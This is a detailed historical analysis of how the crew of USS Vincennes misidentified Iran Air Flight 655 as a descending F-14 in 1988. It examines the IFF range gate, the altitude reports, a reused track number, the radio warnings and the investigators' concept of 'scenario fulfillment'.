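# Scenario Fulfillment and the Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 by USS Vincennes

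## How the airliner was identified as an F-14

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The aircraft was an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. Vincennes, commanded by Captain Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew took the climbing airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. Navy investigators found that the ship's combat system had recorded the flight correctly. They suggested that a crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

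A standing order of the US task force in the Persian Gulf required every radar track that began in Iran to be entered as "unknown assumed enemy". USS Vincennes therefore displayed Flight 655 with this label before anyone in the combat information center (CIC), the room from which the captain fought the ship, had formed a view of what it was. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team traced this label and its replacements through the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

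At 0647 Greenwich time the ship's radar detected a contact 47 nautical miles away, over the runway at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian airliners and fighters shared. As the contact crossed the coast, the operator who tracked new air contacts entered it as an assumed enemy, a label that indicated only the country of departure. Seven minutes later he gave the same label to an Iranian C-130 transport from the same field.

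The order meant that the track stayed in the enemy category until somebody found a reason to take it out, but it did not authorize anyone to fire. The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship could declare an aircraft hostile and engage it, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation that he would have this guidance corrected. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that even if nobody had ever said "F-14", the contact would have stayed an assumed hostile and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He may be right about the captain's obligations, but calling the contact an "F-14" closed the question of what it was, which "unknown" would have left open.

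### The schedule check

The civil timetable was the obvious way to tell that the aircraft was not an enemy. The task force had first sent its ships airline schedules on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. They listed Flight 655 as leaving Bandar Abbas at 9:50 local time (0620 Greenwich) on Tuesdays and Sundays, and the day of the shootdown, 3 July, was a Sunday. The identification supervisor, whose job was to work out what each contact was, had the schedule at his console and looked at it when the track appeared.

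He found no match, partly because the flight had left at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. *The Fog of War*, a short history by the director of the US Navy's historical office (Cox, 2018), gives two further reasons: the CIC was dark, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai are in different time zones. In Cox's account, the anti-air warfare coordinator, the officer nominally in charge of the ship's air defense team, sent a sailor to check and was told there was no such flight.

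Cox's narrative uses a clock three hours ahead of Greenwich, apparently the ships' own time, and so puts the takeoff at 9:47. Someone who compared that time directly with the printed departure time of 9:50 would have thought the flight was three minutes early. With the correct conversion, it was 27 minutes late, and someone who used Dubai time would have thought it was nearly an hour late. Neither Cox's account nor the investigators' finding shows which comparison the crew made, so the time-zone explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

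The lateness is better established, but even that should not have ruled the flight out. Flight 655 was the first of ten civil departures listed for the day, and the next ones were due at 12:40, so it was the only scheduled flight that fit a takeoff at 10:17 (0647 Greenwich time). A half-hour delay is ordinary for an airliner. The delay also moved the takeoff from 0620 to 13 minutes before the hours when F-14s had recently flown from Bandar Abbas. The Department of Defense investigators' list of recent Iranian fighter activity records F-14 patrols from there between 0700 and 0900 Greenwich time on both 1 and 2 July.

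### One reading of Mode II-1100

The Vincennes crew identified the unknown aircraft as an F-14 based on a reading from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The system sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, while Mode II is a military mode. US intelligence had linked Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s.

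The crew of Vincennes could see these replies in two ways. Aegis, the combat system that linked the ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles, automatically queried air tracks every minute and always filed the reply under a track number. The identification supervisor also had a separate readout, the remote control indicator (RCI). The system did not always match a reply on the RCI to a radar track, so the supervisor had to make that connection himself.

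The supervisor matched transponder replies to tracks by distance. The delay between a query and its reply gives the transponder's range, and the RCI showed only replies from inside a "range gate", a band of distance that the operator set. When the supervisor selected ("hooked") the new track, both the aircraft and the gate were over Bandar Abbas. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft toward the ship, but the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas because the operator had to move it by hand.

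At the speeds that Aegis recorded, the airliner covered six to eight nautical miles in 90 seconds. The recorded track shows Flight 655 on a bearing of 025 degrees from Vincennes at 47, 44, 40 and 34 miles, so the airfield at Bandar Abbas was directly behind it as seen from the ship. An antenna pointed at the airliner therefore also pointed at every aircraft parked there. The airliner could be distinguished from those aircraft only by range, and the gate was set to the wrong range.

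A parked aircraft 47 miles away is normally below a ship's radio horizon, but radio waves can travel much farther than usual in a duct, a layer of air near the surface that bends them back down. From the ship's weather readings, the Joint Electronic Warfare Center in Texas inferred that on 3 July there was a strong duct up to about 485 feet and a shallower one up to about 78 feet. It found that the ship's IFF signals would travel well in both. The radar recordings confirmed that the ship's main radar was ducting that morning. A query could therefore have reached a military aircraft on the ground, and the reply could have appeared on the RCI while the supervisor had the airliner selected.

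The data tapes recorded what the operators did at their consoles, so the long selection of the track is well established. The gate was fixed because of how the equipment works. Radar data support the ducting. The evidence for the reading itself is testimony from the supervisor and the many people who heard him announce it.

The source of the reply is known only by inference. Fogarty wrote that an F-4, an F-14 or a C-130 on the ground "could have" produced it. Crist called this plausible but added that nobody could verify the source, and Crowe called it a possibility. Thirty years after the shootdown, Cox wrote that the signal "most likely" came from a parked F-14, but he gave no new evidence for this narrower claim. If he is right, the supervisor did detect an F-14 but was wrong about its location.

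Some details fit the account poorly. The 90 seconds began as the airliner left Bandar Abbas, so they would have ended at around 0649, but the supervisor remembered seeing the code at around 0650, three or four minutes before the engagement. By then the airliner was about 13 miles closer to the ship than the airfield was. The explanation still holds if he had not yet moved the gate, and the investigators warned that some times in their chronology were estimates. The operator who tracked new air contacts recalled a single Mode II reply on his own RCI about two minutes later, when the aircraft was 20 miles out. Crist wrote that the signal came once, while Crowe wrote that it came at least once and possibly twice.

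The Department of Defense investigators noted two other possible sources of confusion. A maintenance check in July found one of the IFF antenna's 16 phase shifters dead and another weak. They judged the fault minor, but it could have allowed stray detections from directions in which the antenna was not pointing. The C-130 that took off just as Vincennes fired its missiles was also transmitting code 11 in Mode I, which an operator could have misread as 1100 in Mode II. It took off too late to explain the announcement at 0650, unless its crew had switched on the transponder before takeoff, as the crew of Flight 655 had.

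### What Aegis recorded, and the second query

While the supervisor was reporting Mode II, the only code Aegis held for the track was Mode III-6760. It held that code from takeoff until the missiles struck. This is among the best-supported facts in the case. The control tower at Bandar Abbas had assigned 6760 and read it back correctly before takeoff, and intelligence sources and statements from the nearby frigate USS Sides supported the ship's tapes. The manufacturer had fitted a standard civil transponder and told the investigators that it had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II.

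Several crew members remembered other codes. The anti-air warfare coordinator said that he too had seen II-1100. An air controller recalled seeing both II-1100 and III-6675 on his character readout (CRO), the small console display for a selected track, and said that he had written the two codes on his console shortly before the missiles hit. The supervisor also gave the Mode III code as 6675, and the ship's report after the action included the same number. The investigators attributed the wrong Mode III codes to imperfect recall. But several people do not usually misremember the same four digits independently, and it seems more likely that one person's number had spread by word of mouth. A second transponder near the airfield could also have produced the code, though no recorded data support this.

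The tactical information coordinator kept the ship's picture of the air situation and passed it to others. After hearing the Mode II report, he checked it by querying the track again and received only a Mode III response. He still reported the aircraft to other units as an F-14.

He had some reason not to treat the second answer as a refutation. Iranian military aircraft had answered in every mode in the past, and at times they had flown along civil air routes. Since any aircraft can answer in Mode III, such an answer could not prove that this one was civil. A Mode II reply was therefore strong evidence for an F-14, but the lack of one was hardly evidence against it. Crowe later reasoned the same way, pointing out that Iranian F-4s had not answered in any mode when they threatened US ships during a sea battle on 18 April.

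This rule can be justified for self-defense, but it is a poor way to identify an aircraft because a single stray reply can outweigh any number of correct ones. The second query also bore on the narrower question of whether this aircraft had sent the 1100, and a reply in Mode III alone was evidence that it had not.

### From one reading to a shared fact

The supervisor said he announced a "possible F-14" and the Mode II code to all stations on the CIC's main internal voice circuit. Vincennes's instructions reserved the circuit for a few coordinators, but many other operators had plugged into it that morning. The crowding made it hard to pass information, and the crew did not always follow the calling procedures. Crew members throughout the CIC remembered hearing "F-14".

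Some of the crew thought the F-14 identification had come from a better source, the ship's separate signals intelligence room, where operators listened to foreign transmissions. The force air-warfare officer, who was the captain's principal adviser on air threats that day, and the sailor who broadcast warnings on the civil distress frequency both believed that this room had reported an F-14. The radar controller thought the room had reported aircraft scrambling from Bandar Abbas, and the tactical information coordinator remembered a "possible F-4". The operator in the signals room testified that he had reported no F-14.

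The inquiry never resolved whether the room gave the first alert. Fogarty thought it probably had, and added that the effect was the same if it had not, since people in the CIC believed it had. Crist approved that opinion with a qualification, noting the room's denial and attributing the authoritative identification to the supervisor's announcement and the entry that followed. The Department of Defense chronology lists the supposed signals report under 0647, the minute of takeoff, and the Mode II announcement under 0650. If the talk of an F-14 did begin first, people around the supervisor already expected an F-14 when he read the code.

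The tactical information coordinator then reported the track to other units over a radio net as "Astro", the code word for an F-14, without the qualifier "possible". An operator attached an F-14 tag to the track on the large-screen display, the shared tactical picture in front of the captain. Such a tag is a short piece of text typed beside a symbol, and it doesn't show how strong the evidence for the identification is. One officer called out that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft, but the F-14 tag remained on the display.

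Also at 0650, the force air-warfare officer told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an inbound Iranian F-14 was 32 miles out and had ignored a challenge. A minute later he said that Vincennes intended to engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and asked whether Less concurred. Less agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He was aboard his flagship in Bahrain, where the data link was out of order, so he had no radar picture of his own to compare with the report. He told investigators that the identification as an F-14 was among his reasons for agreeing.

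To the officers at the end of this chain, several sources could appear to agree. Crist wrote that the force air-warfare officer took the reports of the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor together as confirming an F-14. But the coordinator had no independent reading, and his own query had failed to reproduce the supervisor's reading. The air-warfare officer also took the lack of any contradiction from the signals room as support for the identification.

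### The radio warnings

Less's condition made the radio warnings very important. Vincennes was already broadcasting warnings on two emergency frequencies, one military (243.0 MHz) and one international (121.5 MHz). Over successive broadcasts, the crew identified the aircraft more definitely on one frequency but left its identity open on the other.

| Time (Greenwich) | Frequency | How the ship addressed the aircraft |
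|---|---|---|
| 0649 | Military | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft" |
| 0650 | International | "Unknown aircraft" |
| 0651 | Military | "Iranian fighter" |
| 0651 | International | "Unidentified aircraft" |
| 0652 | Military | "Iran aircraft fighter" |
| 0652 | International | "Unknown aircraft" |
| 0652 | Military | "Iranian F-14" |
| 0653 | International (from Sides) | By position and transponder code |
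| 0654 | Military | By course and speed |

That makes five warnings on the military frequency and four on the international one, the same totals the Department of Defense investigators give. Cox counts seven military warnings and three international ones. Vincennes did send three on the international frequency, since Sides sent the fourth, but Cox's count of seven matches nothing in the chronology.

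The five warnings on the military frequency had little chance of reaching an airliner. The task force's arrival briefing had told ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency. The words "Iranian F-14" went out only there, so the crew of Flight 655 was unlikely to hear them.

The crew might have heard calls on the international emergency frequency. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the United States issued a notice asking all aircraft in the region to monitor the emergency frequencies. The notice went to the Iranian government through official channels, but whether it reached this pilot is unknown. Crowe called the failure to listen and respond "significantly negligent". Fogarty's team was more sympathetic. The flight was short, and the pilot was talking to approach control and the air traffic center in Tehran as he climbed. The team concluded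 that he was probably not monitoring the emergency frequency.

The pilot of Flight 655 was certainly listening to air traffic control, but the US ships did not call him on those frequencies. Each ship in the Gulf had only one radio for the civil VHF band. The crews kept it on 121.5 MHz, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour or more. Iranian controllers could have relayed the US warnings, but they either did not hear them or did not pass them on.

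Even if the pilot heard a warning, he had to work out from its figures that it was meant for him. The broadcasts told an "unknown aircraft" on a course of about 207 degrees, at 350 knots and 7,000 feet, to turn to 270. One control center in the area handled nearly 1,800 commercial flights a week, and his altitude was changing by the minute. He was on a scheduled flight in his assigned airway, using the transponder code the tower had given him, and had no reason to think of himself as unknown. The investigators found that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. Including his code, 6760, would have made it clear. Only the warning from Sides included a transponder code, and it came at 0653, when the aircraft was about 15 miles from Vincennes and the ship's captain was in his last minute of deciding whether to fire.

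An airliner's crew could hear a warning, recognize that it was meant for them and follow it. On 8 June a British Airways flight approaching Dubai had answered a challenge from the frigate USS Halyburton and turned as instructed, which led to a near miss with another civil aircraft. But the Halyburton had issued challenges almost continuously, while Flight 655 had about three minutes between the first international warning and the last.

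When the aircraft was about 20 miles away, the crew of Vincennes also received permission to illuminate it with fire-control radar, which a fighter pilot would notice on his warning receiver. Airliners normally carry no such receiver, and according to the Department of Defense findings, the Navy does not expect them to react. Radio silence and an unchanged course were therefore what one would expect from an airliner whose crew was busy on other frequencies. The CIC crew treated both as evidence of hostility, and the captain later listed the unanswered warnings among his reasons for firing.

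### The equipment trap and the expectation

The RCI let an operator select one aircraft and read another's reply unless he remembered a manual step. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the selected track and review how it trained operators on the RCI's settings. Either change could have kept the false code out of the CIC without requiring anyone to be calmer or less suspicious.

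The crew took code 1100 to mean an F-14 because they knew that Iranian F-14s used it and had reason to expect one. At least one F-14 had moved to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and the task force had warned its ships about it the next day. The force air-warfare officer admitted that this deployment had influenced his judgment, as had the intelligence warnings for the Fourth of July weekend and the ongoing gun battle with Iranian boats. Crews' recent experience also supported the assumption that a challenged aircraft was military. Of the 150 challenges that US ships in the Gulf issued between 2 June and 2 July, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial ones.

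That background made the code believable but did not produce it. In a quiet month, a stray 1100 might have prompted the supervisor to recheck his gate, or the second query might have settled the matter. On 3 July the second query came back without Mode II, and the identification stood. If the signals room's denial is accurate, expectation also seems to have caused an error without any faulty reading, since several people remembered a report of Iranian fighters that nobody had made. A gate that followed the airliner would not have prevented that error.

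## How a climbing aircraft was reported as descending

Flight 655 climbed from takeoff until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Yet shortly before he fired, the captain of Vincennes heard that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed as it headed for his ship. The fixed range gate probably caused the false transponder code. The investigators found no equally firm cause for the mistaken report of a descent, which Admiral Crowe called "by far the most puzzling mistake".

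The ship's displays made the mistake easier to make. The CRO on an operator's console gave altitude as a single number, and the large-screen display could not show live altitude. An operator had to remember an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended that the Navy look at adding the word "ascending" or "descending" to the large screen.

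### The data from Dahlgren

Vincennes recorded data from the computers that ran its radar, its command-and-decision consoles and its weapons. A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July, and analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them the next day. They copied the tapes and converted the data into a second-by-second list of each track's position, height, speed and transponder replies. Less than 1 percent of one tape failed to copy, and the analysts considered the missing data non-critical. The head of Dahlgren's Aegis office told the inquiry that the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with.

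The airliner was climbing, beyond reasonable doubt. The tapes held altitudes from two separate sources, the ship's radar and the airliner's transponder, and neither showed a descent. The radar altitude rose to 13,500 feet at impact, and the transponder gave 12,900 feet a few seconds earlier. At about 0654 the pilot also told controllers at Bandar Abbas that he was passing 12,000 feet on his way to 14,000, and sailors on the frigate Sides watched the aircraft climb.

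Dahlgren could also reconstruct which buttons the operators pressed at the command-and-decision consoles. The button presses show which track an operator had selected, and therefore which numbers his CRO displayed, but not whether he read them.

All the evidence that anyone reported a descent before the launch is testimony, because the record has two gaps. The analysts could not extract data from the Aegis Display System, the consoles of the captain, the force air-warfare officer and the tactical action officer, who ran the fight against the boats. The ship's voice recorder covered radio nets, and the Department of Defense investigators' list of its channels includes none of the internal circuits on which crew members told each other the altitude.

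### Recorded and remembered figures

The table combines the tape data with statements from the crew. The fourth column gives figures from recordings of the ship's radio warnings. The last column gives what crew members told investigators in interviews from 6 July onward and at the hearing of 13 to 19 July.

| Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Recorded speed (knots) | Broadcast by Vincennes at the time | Remembered afterward |
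|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 4,000 (interpolated) | not listed | 4,000 feet, 303 knots | 9,800 feet (force air-warfare officer) |
| 29–30 | 7,000 | about 350 | 7,000 feet, 350–353 knots | 8,000–9,000 feet (anti-air warfare coordinator); 9,000 feet (an air controller) |
| 25 | 8,400 | not listed | – | 12,000 feet (tracker of new contacts) |
| 22 | 9,200 | about 360 | 9,000 feet, 360 knots, slightly earlier | 10,300 feet (combat systems coordinator) |
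| 20 | about 10,000 | 360 | 10,000 feet, 360 knots | 9,000 feet (air controller); "decreasing" (missile system supervisor) |
| 16 | 11,230 | 371 | – | never above 11,000 feet (force air-warfare officer) |
| 15 | 11,000–11,400 | not listed | – | 11,000 feet (tactical information coordinator); 7,700 feet (air controller); 7,800 feet, 450 knots (sailor broadcasting on the international frequency) |
| 12 | 12,370 | 380 | – | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending (identification supervisor) |
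| 10 (launch) | 12,950 | 385 | 385 knots, no altitude, just before launch | 10,000 feet, declining (tactical information coordinator); 7,800 feet (tracker of new contacts); 6,000–7,000 feet (anti-air warfare coordinator) |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 383 | – | 7,000–7,800 feet at 6 miles (three operators) |

The altitudes that Vincennes broadcast never decreased, and all were about right. The operator who tracked new air contacts made the warnings on the military frequency, reading out 4,000, then 7,000, then 9,000 feet. In his last warning he gave the speed as 385 knots, while a voice in the background called for the Standard missile, the ship's anti-aircraft weapon. But he later told investigators that the aircraft had peaked at 12,000 feet, had begun to descend when it was between 25 and 20 miles away, and was at 7,800 feet at 10 miles. He also remembered reading out speeds about 100 knots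 slower than those on the international frequency, though in the recordings the two never differ by more than 13 knots.

The errors in the last column also follow a pattern. Most of the altitudes remembered for ranges beyond 20 miles are too high, and nearly all of those remembered for 15 miles or less are too low. Together they form a dive from around 10,000 or 12,000 feet to under 8,000. People who had concluded that the aircraft was diving may have later remembered a starting height that fit. But men on Sides, who did not think it was diving, misremembered heights too. That ship's tactical action officer recalled the airliner being at about 10,000 feet as it left Bandar Abbas, when it was at about 2,500. Unlike the others, though, nobody from Sides in the investigators' chronology remembered a descent.

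### What the crew said before the launch

Crowe wrote that the first report of decreasing altitude came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Nobody recorded the circuit, so the time of the report could not have been measured. The figure appears to be the interval between the aircraft reaching a range of about 15 miles and the captain turning the firing key. Fogarty's team found that the captain received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, which they placed at about 0653:45. He turned the key at 0654:05, 20 seconds later. At the recorded speed, however, the aircraft was 15 miles away at about 0653:32, which makes the interval 33 seconds. The first false report would have come during that interval.

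The tactical information coordinator's own testimony leaves even less time. He recalled no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles. He said he reported a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9 as the missiles left. The tape data put the aircraft about 11.5 miles away when the captain turned the key, close to the 11 miles given in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. If the coordinator's ranges are right, he first reported a descent about five seconds after the captain turned the key. But the tapes put the launch at 10 miles, not 9, so his ranges may all be a mile short, in which case his first report came about five seconds before the captain turned the key.

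General Crist allowed for a longer period, writing that the force air-warfare officer told the captain of a rapid descent within the final minute and 40 seconds. The reviewers disagreed about how much the reports mattered to the captain's decision.

A few crew members placed the descent even earlier. The operator who tracked new contacts said he had announced it on another internal circuit when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away, without giving a track number. He thought the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator had noticed it as well. The operator who had put the F-14 tag on the large screen remembered the aircraft at 8,000 feet and descending near the corner of Qeshm Island, about 30 miles out. The sailor on the international frequency did not recall hearing any descent reports on the tracker's circuit. Crowe counted three crew members who supported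 the coordinator's belief, but said it was unclear whether they had reached it independently. These accounts of an early descent are hard to accept, because the altitudes in the ship's own warnings rose from 7,000 to 10,000 feet over the same miles.

### Memories of the fall

Fogarty's team traced one remembered altitude to radar readings taken after the missiles hit. The air controller supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles, but the missiles hit it at eight miles, so it was never six miles away while it was still flying. The radar kept tracking it as it fell through 10,500 feet at 0655:04, 8,300 feet at 0655:14 and 6,500 feet at 0655:24. It passed 7,800 feet 33 seconds after impact. The same explanation fits two other operators, who remembered the aircraft at 7,000 feet and six miles when it was hit, although the investigators applied it only to the supervisor.

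The tapes also suggest where the operator who tracked new contacts got the figure of 7,800 feet. He had switched briefly to an Iranian C-130 that took off as Vincennes launched its missiles, and he selected the airliner again at 0654:41, two seconds before the first missile struck. If he kept it selected, his CRO showed the aircraft's altitude as it fell. He told the inquiry that he could not get the figure out of his mind.

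Others recalled the same altitude, 7,800 feet, but placed it at earlier moments, and they had time to pick it up from each other before the first interviews. One crew member remembered hearing after the shot that the altitude had been 7,800 feet. By 0727 the task force had sent its superiors a message giving an altitude and speed for the supposed F-14. The ship's report at 1630 gave 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots. The interviews began three days later.

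The 1630 report combined figures from different moments. It put the aircraft nine miles away on a bearing of 005 degrees, which fits the recorded track about ten seconds after launch. The altitude it gave fits the track about 45 seconds after that, when the aircraft was falling. The report also gave a course of 185 degrees, while the tapes recorded about 210. An aircraft on a bearing of 005 would be on a course of 185 if it were flying straight at the ship, so whoever wrote the report may have assumed that the aircraft was attacking and worked out the course from the bearing.

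The fall therefore explains the remembered 7,800 feet well, and better than the climb does. The aircraft also passed that height while climbing, but it was then about 27 miles out, and the people who gave the figure placed the aircraft within 15 miles. The fall cannot explain anything the crew said before the missiles hit. It is unclear whether it explains the 445 to 450 knots, because the published chronology gives no speeds for the falling aircraft.

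### Ranges taken for altitudes

Fogarty wrote that, in the excitement, the tactical information coordinator might have given only ranges in his spoken reports, which listeners took for altitudes. The coordinator might also have misread his character readout (CRO) and swapped range and altitude. Fogarty called this "entirely possible" and did not develop it, but several details in the record support it.

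The timing fits the explanation that ranges were mistaken for altitudes. According to the chronology, the coordinator began calling out the range whenever the circuit was free once the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Fogarty's team found that the altitude information went wrong after that point. The last altitude the coordinator remembered from before the change was 11,000 feet. Someone who had heard "11,000 feet" and then heard the numbers 11, 10 and 9 could easily have taken them for thousands of feet.

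The reported rate of descent also fits the explanation that the coordinator read the aircraft's range as its altitude. Crist wrote that the coordinator reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly how fast a range in miles falls when read as thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. The tapes put it at 12,950 feet at that distance and show it climbing about 300 feet per mile.

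This evidence is circumstantial, and nobody testified to making or hearing such a mix-up. The first version, in which only the listeners were mistaken, also conflicts with the coordinator's testimony that he reported a falling altitude. The second version, in which he swapped the numbers on his own readout, avoids that conflict. Neither version explains the reports of increasing speed, unless those reports exaggerated a real increase from 360 to 385 knots. The two versions also don't explain the descents that others remembered at 20 miles and beyond, where a range misread as an altitude in thousands of feet would have put the aircraft far too high.

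### The reused track number

Another explanation involves the numbers that ships used to identify radar contacts. US and allied ships shared their radar tracks over Link 11, an automatic data link. At 0647 Vincennes reported the airliner as track 4474. A minute later Sides reported the same aircraft as track 4131. The computer on Vincennes matched the two tracks to one aircraft. It kept responsibility for reporting the aircraft but adopted the number from Sides, and sent the other ships a message to drop 4474. The tactical information coordinator remembered the number changing while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away.

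At 0651 the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and transmitted a friendly strike aircraft under the airliner's old number, 4474. The aircraft was over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the southeast. During the next minute an operator on Vincennes, who had followed the airliner under 4474 a few minutes earlier, selected that number for five seconds. His CRO would now have shown an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Forty seconds later the track disappeared from the ship's system.

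In Cox's version, this confusion affected what the captain was told. When he asked for an update on 4474, he was told it was "descending, speed 450 knots", which was true of a US Navy jet descending to its carrier. Cox lists two sources for his history as a whole, the investigation and *The Twilight War* (2012) by the historian David Crist (not the general of the same surname who endorsed the investigation). The Department of Defense chronology does not include the exchange, and it gives only one altitude for the jet, so it cannot show whether the jet was descending.

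The theory's origin is unclear. The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, an online collection of government records, reprints part of the abstract of a systems-analysis study. According to the abstract, the study's quantitative findings support an argument by Captain Rogers that included "a track number issue and the existence of another aircraft". Rogers therefore made some form of this argument himself, but the passage does not include his evidence or the date he first made it.

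A redacted version of the investigation may have left the question unresolved. It shows that someone selected 4474 for five seconds after the airliner's number changed, but it blanks out the entry about HMS Manchester, so its readers couldn't learn that a friendly aircraft now had that number.

Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover" only in a narrow sense. He found that no two aircraft on Link 11 carried the number 4131 at the same time, so an operator who asked for 4131 could not have received another aircraft's data. That finding does not exclude the error Cox describes, in which 4474 was reassigned from one aircraft to another and somebody kept using the old number. None of Fogarty's opinions addresses that error.

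The speed is the strongest point in the theory's favor. The jet's 448 knots lies between the 445 and 450 that the crew remembered, and none of the other three explanations gives a specific source for those figures. The jet's altitude of 11,900 feet is also close to the 12,000 feet that the operator who tracked new contacts remembered at 25 miles, about when his colleague had 4474 selected. If somebody read out the jet's altitude and then the airliner's 9,000 feet, listeners would have heard a drop of nearly 3,000 feet, even if neither aircraft was descending. This would fit the descents that some of the crew remembered between 25 and 20 miles. But no testimony shows that anyone read out the two altitudes this way, and the matching numbers could be a coincidence.

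The theory fits the last half-minute poorly. The operator selected 4474 between 0652:00 and 0653:00, and it left the system 40 seconds later, by about 0653:45 at the latest. That is roughly when, by Fogarty's estimate, the altitude reports first went wrong. If the captain asked his question in the final seconds, no one could have looked up 4474. If he asked earlier, he received the false answer when Fogarty's team believed he was getting correct altitudes, at least on the main internal circuit.

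The 7,800 feet is also hard to explain, because the jet would have had to lose about 4,100 feet in 40 seconds, or more than 6,000 feet a minute, to reach that height before the track disappeared. Anyone who read the whole CRO would also have seen a range of 110 miles, which could hardly belong to an aircraft about to attack. Cox's exchange can't be disproved, because the recordings of the internal circuits and the captain's console are missing, but the surviving evidence shows only one brief look at the wrong track.

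### Distortion by expectation

Fogarty's formal opinion was that the tactical information coordinator, after hearing the Mode II report, unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already expected. On the advice of a Navy medical team, Crist accepted this as the most reasonable explanation. Crist argued that the coordinator's CRO would have shown a steadily rising altitude, so the coordinator could not have been reporting what was on it. Crowe was less satisfied and wrote that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reported descent with the data.

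The main evidence for distortion is the direction of the errors. The ship's report that afternoon described the airliner as lower, faster and aimed more directly at Vincennes than the tapes showed, and each of these errors made it look more like an attacker. Random misreadings should sometimes have made it look more harmless than it was. Expectation could also explain why the coordinator did not doubt his own reading when it suddenly changed from a climb to a dive.

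Expectation alone does not explain when the error began. The coordinator was reporting the aircraft to other units as an F-14 by 0650, but the altitudes that reached the captain stayed correct for more than three minutes afterward. If the coordinator's belief was enough to cause a climb to be reported as a descent, the error should have begun sooner. The belief also does not explain a descent rate of 1,000 feet per mile.

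A swap of range and altitude would explain both the timing and the rate of the reported descent, and it is compatible with Fogarty's opinion. A tired operator calling out numbers in a hurry can confuse two of them whatever he believes. He is more likely to notice the mistake if the result looks wrong, but on 3 July the coordinator expected to see a diving F-14. Together, the two explanations fit the spoken reports better than either does alone. The aircraft's fall after impact accounts for most of the low altitudes that the crew remembered. The source of the 445-knot figure has not been established.

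## What scenario fulfillment means

The tapes showed what data the ship's consoles held, and the tactical information coordinator testified about what he had reported. Neither explained how a climbing aircraft came to be reported as descending. Fogarty asked for medical advice, and the Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to Bahrain. They introduced the term "scenario fulfillment" to the case in their written statement.

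### The medical team's statement

The two specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed on the afternoon of 19 July, too late to question witnesses there or suggest questions to the investigators. Fogarty dated his report 28 July, so they had at most nine days. The Department of Defense record of their visit doesn't show whether they ever spoke to the coordinator.

Fogarty asked the team whether the situation on 3 July had affected the crew's ability to "perceive and relay" data. In an opinion that he said drew heavily on the team's conclusions, he wrote that after the Mode II report the coordinator seemed to have altered the "data flow" without meaning to, so that the evidence would "fit a preconceived scenario". He added "scenario fulfillment" in brackets. The opinion did not settle whether the coordinator had misread the numbers or had read them correctly and reported something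 else.

General Crist quoted the team's statement that the concept of scenario fulfillment could seem to apply. The coordinator had no doubt that an Iranian F-14 was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. In that state, according to the statement, "the mind may reject incongruent data and facilitate misperception which promote internal consistency". Crist named fatigue, combat, stress and tension as the causes. On this account, stress made the coordinator more likely to misperceive data in ways that fit the scenario.

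The full statement does not appear to be public. The investigators listed it as Enclosure 18, but the released report contains only Crist's quotations and Fogarty's summary. Censors blacked out the name Crist gave with the quotation. Without the full statement, readers cannot check what evidence the team used or whether it considered other explanations, such as a swap of range and altitude.

It is also unclear whether the term is older than July 1988. The phrase "the concept of" suggests the team borrowed an existing idea, but neither Fogarty nor Crist cited a source. The enclosures include one magazine article, J. L. Boyes's "Testing Human Stress in C3I" from March 1987, but nothing in the released report connects the article to the term.

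### Four conditions

The team's wording and Fogarty's together imply four conditions:

1. A person already believes in a scenario.
2. An ambiguous cue seems to show that it is happening.
3. Accurate data that contradict it are available to him.
4. Without intending to, he perceives or reports those data in a form that fits the scenario.

The third and fourth conditions do most of the work. Someone who receives false information and acts on it has distorted nothing.

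The crew of Vincennes had a detailed scenario to draw on. In February 1988, before they deployed, they had trained against simulated terrorist aircraft and small boats. On 18 April, Iranian F-4s had taken off from Bandar Abbas while US ships fought Iranian vessels in the same waters. On 3 July, Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when Flight 655 took off from the same airfield. Captain Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, later gave the April precedent as one of his reasons for suspecting the airliner.

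The task force's standing guidance made the scenario hard to disprove. It ranked a suicide attack as the most serious threat and described the likely attacker as a craft that would seem to operate in a "normal" manner until it struck. Anyone who took this literally could suspect an attack even from an aircraft that behaved exactly like an airliner.

The stray Mode II reply was the ambiguous cue. According to both Fogarty and Crist, the coordinator became certain when the identification supervisor announced the reply.

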